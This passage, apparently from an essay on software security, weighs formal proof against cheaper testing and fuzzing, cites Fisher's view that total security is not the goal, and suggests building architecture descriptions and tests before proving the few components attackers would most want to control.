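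That is a good reason to spend more on security, but not necessarily on proof. Testing and fuzzing would find many of the simple bugs for much less money. Fisher doesn't ask for proof everywhere. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, a podcast recorded after she left DARPA, she says total security shouldn't be the goal, since a house that nobody could break into would be useless to an owner who lost the keys. She says choosing which property to prove, and how much effort to spend on it, is part of the art.

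The lower levels also partly answer Galois' objection that the benefits come late. An extracted architecture can reveal a forgotten network port within weeks, and a description of valid inputs helps a fuzzer generate better test cases. A team with few tests should first buy the architecture, the input description and more tests. It can then decide on level 4 or 5 for the two or three components that an attacker would most want to control.
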